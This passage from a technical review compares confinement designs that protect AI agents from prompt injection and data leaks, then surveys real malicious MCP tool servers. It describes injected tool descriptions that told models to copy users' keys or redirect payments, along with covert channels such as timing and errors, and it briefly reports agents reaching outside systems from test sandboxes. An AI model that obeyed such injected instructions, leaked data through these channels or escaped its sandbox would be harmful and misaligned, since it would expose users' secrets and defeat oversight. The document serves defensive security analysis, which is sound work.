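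| o4-mini-high, LACUNA | 55.5% | 71.4% | 66.0% | 49.5% | 1 |

Each design was tested against more than 900 attacks per model, and few succeeded. With o4-mini-high, TACIT's completion rate was 28 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on office tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks, though Odersky and colleagues call the two designs' rates comparable. The table has no results for an unprotected agent, so it cannot show how much any of the designs reduces task completion.

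TACIT's one failure came from a hotel review that recommended a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review to the user, which AgentDojo counted as a successful attack. The policy allowed the user to see reviews, so no confidential data leaked. LACUNA's failures may be more serious. Zhao and colleagues warn that an attacker can still get the model to misuse a capability that the task needs.

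The FIDES experiments do include an unprotected agent. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on it and none on FIDES with its policies on. The policies greatly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Same agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
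| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks, and OpenAI's o1 used the variables better than GPT-4o did. Even so, a fall of more than 45 points in the bank and Slack tasks is too large to call "modest", as the researchers did. The labels also favored the defense, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company would have to label its fields without knowing where attacks will come from.

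Later tests of CaMeL mostly confirm that its security depends on the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL on the model MiMo-v2.5 when the policies were off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file, which gave the attacker control despite the separation between the two models. FIDES blocks most bank tasks of this kind, because following instructions in an untrusted file lets untrusted data control the agent.

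*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that some attacks succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode but none against its strict mode, which also tracks what data reveals when it influences the plan's decisions. The paper adds that writing complete policies is much harder in real settings. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks, tested CaMeL with several models and found that few succeeded.

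Scoring also affects these results. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful even when a policy blocked the tool call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore tests FIDES's policy with a second score, which counts an attack as failed if the policy denied all the identifiable calls the attack needed.

### Trust and existing tools

CaMeL and FIDES require the company to trust their software, the policies and whoever assigns the labels. FIDES also assumes that attackers cannot observe what the agent sends to its models. The salaries may therefore reach the model's provider, which TACIT treats as a possible attacker. Odersky and colleagues object that systems like CaMeL lose track of labels once data enters a model's conversation. FIDES largely answers this objection by labeling the conversation itself, but it blocks more actions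 as a result.

None of the four lets a company connect any existing tool and get the full guarantee. An existing agent can use TACIT without modification, but each tool needs a Scala interface. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues wrote wrappers that label what each tool returns. These labels are unreliable if a malicious tool secretly keeps data from earlier calls, so the tool still needs separate confinement.

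*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) places its checks between the agent and existing MCP servers. A policy engine issues a signed token for each approved call, valid for a short time and a limited number of uses. The engine also checks whether sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, come only from untrusted data. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4. The company still has to write the policy and decide which sources to trust.

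Confinement can also require models to process many more tokens, or units of text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both label-based designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent used. The FIDES version added 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

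### Channels that remain

A pure function can still stop with an error, and the error message might contain a salary. TACIT cannot ban such exceptions, because ordinary events such as running out of memory cause them. Instead, it catches them and turns them into values that can stay classified. In the AgentDojo tests, TACIT hid the error completely, so a failed computation could look to the model like a successful one. CaMeL's form of Python also allows exceptions, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that these and other language features prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

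Running time is another channel. The cloud model could write a pure function that runs forever if a chosen bit of a salary is 1 and finishes if it is 0. TACIT's types allow this, and whether a result arrives reveals the bit to the model. Seventeen such calls could reveal a complete salary. A time limit would stop the function, but the timeout would presumably still reveal the bit. Odersky and colleagues exclude leaks through timing and termination, and Costa and colleagues exclude those through timing.

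TACIT's local model could also leak the salaries if it retains data from earlier requests. A program might send it the classified salaries, then ask for them in an ordinary request. TACIT would return the answer as plain text, which the cloud model can read. The types ensure that the local model receives no capabilities, but they cannot stop it from retaining data between requests. Whoever runs the local model must therefore enforce Lampson's requirement of memorylessness separately, for example by starting a new conversation for every request.

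## Reports from deployed tool servers

In the experiments, researchers wrote most of the malicious tools themselves. Since September 2025, security companies have also reported malicious tools that outside developers published and users downloaded. The first well-known case was an e-mail server called `postmark-mcp`, which sent its users' data to its developer, much as Lampson's service leaks data to its owner.

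### The e-mail server that copied in its developer

Postmark delivers e-mail for other firms' software, and `postmark-mcp` let an AI agent send messages through it. According to Koi, the security company that found the leak, the developer had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package.

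Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an address the developer controlled in the BCC field of every e-mail. The developer received a copy of each message, and the other recipients could not see the extra address. The output to the agent showed only that the e-mail had gone out as requested.

The data left through what Lampson calls a legitimate channel, a category that also includes a service's bill. An egress allowlist would not have stopped this leak, because the tool had to contact Postmark to do its job, and Postmark delivered the extra copy. Lampson's masking rule would have worked, because it requires that the customer determine everything in the message, including the recipients. To apply the rule, a trusted program would have to compare the recipients in the tool's request with those the agent had asked for.

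The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version two days later. OSV, a public database of software flaws, added an entry for it, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September, so the leak had no public record for about nine days. Koi's monitoring software had flagged a change in the package's behavior, and Koi's researchers then read the code.

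These dates do not fit well with Koi's description of a tool that teams came to trust over 15 clean versions, because all 15 would have appeared within two days. Koi estimated that the package was sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails a day, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each of the resulting 300 organizations sent 10 to 50 e-mails a day. Koi called this a guess, and The Hacker News counted only 1,643 downloads in total.

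When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying, but it remained on machines where people had already installed it. Users could still find out whether it had affected them by checking their e-mail logs for the extra address.

### Later cases

In May 2026, Xakep's *Создатель вредоносного npm-пакета случайно слил собственные данные* described an npm package that posed as a tool for synchronizing work files with GitHub. The package logged in to GitHub, created its target repository if it did not exist, and uploaded everything in a folder where Claude, Anthropic's AI model, keeps users' files. This is one of the leaks Lampson described, in which a program writes data to a permanent file that the program's owner can read later. An allowlist would probably have failed here too, since a tool that synchronizes files with GitHub has to connect to GitHub. A stricter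 rule that permitted requests only to the user's existing repository might have worked.

The security company OX Security found the package after 676 downloads, though nobody knows how many led to an installation. Its author had accidentally left a private GitHub token in the code, which let the researchers trace the stolen data.

A campaign in February 2026 used a local file instead. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes packages that added a rogue MCP server to the settings of several coding assistants. The server's three tools looked harmless, but each contained a prompt injection that told the model to read the user's private keys and passwords and copy them to a local folder. Other parts of the malware could send data out later.

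An allowlist for the rogue server alone would not have stopped this, because the server did not have to send anything itself. The malware sent data through GitHub and used the domain name system as a fallback. A program can hide data in the website names it looks up, so an allowlist that checks connections but not lookups would miss that data. Limiting which files the assistant could read would have protected the keys. The malware also waited at least 48 hours before starting its second stage, so a short trial would have missed that stage.

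An allowlist would have worked better against a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for code editors. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reported that the tampered version, found by the security company Phorion, was available in one marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 and affected at most 5,000 users. It sent details of the machine directly to the attacker's server, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. It also opened a connection that let the attacker reach the machine.

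This resembles Lampson's leak through a message to a waiting process. An allowlist that covered the extension and every program it started would have blocked both connections. However, the extension also changed the user's files so that its code would run again after a restart, when it might be outside the sandbox. The sandbox would have had to block those changes too.

Anthropic did not write the malicious version, so the data went to someone other than the tool's real author. The same seems to be true of two other cases:

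- OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of the MCP server published by Postman, a company unrelated to Postmark, and links them to reports about a worm that spread through npm packages.
- Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reported that a compromised memory plugin for the AI agent OpenClaw installed separate programs that sent out developers' secrets. Whether an allowlist would have stopped them depends on where they sent the secrets and whether it also covered programs that the plugin started.

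Confinement works the same way whether the author or an intruder added the malicious code, but it would not have helped in a breach at the German web host Mittwald. David (2026) describes in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* how an attacker exploited a flaw in Mittwald's own MCP server, read customers' session tokens, and compromised 56 customer projects. The server was not designed to leak data, and customers could not have sandboxed it because it ran on Mittwald's side.

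### What surveys of public servers measure

These cases show that such leaks happen, but not how common they are, since unnoticed leaks go unreported. Every known discoverer of the malicious code was a security company that sells protection against the threat. Surveys are broader, but most measure what servers could do rather than what they have done.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, collected 2,562 servers from the directory MCP Market and searched their source code for sensitive operations. They found network operations in 1,438 servers (56 percent), system operations such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48 percent), and file operations in 613 (24 percent).

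Bühler and colleagues took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars on another directory, PulseMCP, and could download 296 of them. The manifests they generated show what these servers need to do their jobs:

| Permission | Share of 296 servers |
|---|---|
| Make outgoing network connections | 83.1% |
| Read environment variables | 79.6% |
| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |

At least 57 percent of the servers therefore need both network access and permission to read files, which is enough to leak a file if nothing else restricts them. The generated manifests appear fairly accurate. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the two versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries. Most of the disagreements were permissions that the generator missed.

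The two surveys' results differ partly because they measured different things. Li and colleagues searched for particular operations and skipped the outside packages servers rely on, while Bühler and colleagues' generator also used the documentation. Popular servers may also differ from the rest. Either way, an empty allowlist is the safest setting for the salary file but would break a large share of public servers.

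*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined the tools on 1,360 servers for their possible use in an attack and found at least one risky tool on 370 of the servers (27.2 percent). It counted 121 servers with tools that bring in outside text, 149 with tools that read private data, and 89 with tools that can send data out. These counts add up to only 359, fewer than the 370 reported, so at least one of the figures appears to be wrong. Only two servers had all three kinds of tool, so an attack that needs all three would usually have to combine several servers, with the model passing data between them.

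Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a larger survey by OX Security, which covered 15,465 servers from three public registries. The servers used 5,095 different hostnames, more than 2 percent of which no longer resolved. Some of the names were for sale. If a company's allowlist still includes such a name, whoever buys it can receive the company's data without violating the allowlist. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX found no vetting by the marketplaces.

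Between July and October 2026, OX examined 542,207 components, including npm packages and MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 82 percent of the malicious MCP servers were already malicious in the first version OX saw, so `postmark-mcp`, with its 15 clean versions, was unusual. It also says that 67 percent of servers, apparently counting only those OX had flagged, ran on the publisher's own machines, where outsiders can neither inspect nor confine the code.

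A customer who inspects a local server may still end up running different code. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that one server, which the network security company Corelight had configured to stay at a fixed release, ran with 15 different sets of underlying packages in five weeks. Of 35 servers that Corelight reviewed, 23 had recommended installation methods that could change the code in this way. Corelight then froze five servers completely, and their packages stayed the same through 457 starts over two weeks. However, frozen packages also miss security fixes. A sandbox enforces the same limits whichever package versions are installed.

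### Permissions and default settings

None of these surveys measures what share of installed servers run with the user's full permissions. The researchers mostly studied published code and public addresses, not the settings on users' machines. But *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirms that local servers usually start under the user's identity, with access to the user's files.

The security company Sophos reports that most agent harnesses, the programs that run a model and its tools, include some form of sandboxing, but that users often have to turn it on. A customer also needs to check what the sandbox covers. If it covers only the commands that the agent runs, a tool server that the host starts separately may still have full access.

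Tool servers still need a sandbox even when users must approve their requests. When OX tested Claude Code, a malicious server asked to read a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow this. The server then read a file that typically holds passwords, without another prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's account of the OX survey, Anthropic replied that this was the setting's documented behavior.

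Enabling a sandbox does not guarantee isolation. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had reached outside systems from test environments meant to be isolated.

### The observed channels and the tested ones

The reported cases used several of the same channels as the controlled attacks:

| How the data leaves | Controlled attacks | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to an unlisted host | Allowlists blocked it | Tampered Claude Code extension |
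| Private data in a request to a permitted host | Allowlists missed it | Package posing as a GitHub tool |
| Changed recipient in a permitted request | AgentBound missed it | `postmark-mcp` |
| File left for another program | Tested with a pair of tools | Rogue server of February 2026 |
| Data hidden in the tool's reply | Tested | None of these cases |
| Timing | Measured | None of these cases |

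The closest experiment to `postmark-mcp` was a puppet attack that Bühler and colleagues ran against AgentBound. The poisoned description of a server that tells the time instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. AgentBound could not prevent this because the request still went to a permitted service and only the recipient had changed.

Germline execution would probably not have stopped `postmark-mcp` either. Aun and colleagues define a destination as the host that receives a request. Postmark's host is allowed to see the whole e-mail, so adding a recipient gives it no data it is not cleared for. CaMeL and FIDES can check the recipients that the agent passes to a tool, but this server added the extra recipient after the point where they would check. The experiments focused on which data a permitted host receives, but the first well-known case depended on what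 that host did with the data.

The reported cases include no hidden replies or timing channels, but this is weak evidence that attackers do not use them. Security companies often find malicious packages by looking for suspicious code or new connections. An added BCC address is easy for anyone reading the code to recognize, but a salary hidden in a reference number might look like an ordinary identifier. Attackers also have little reason to use a slow covert channel while they can send the data over the network.
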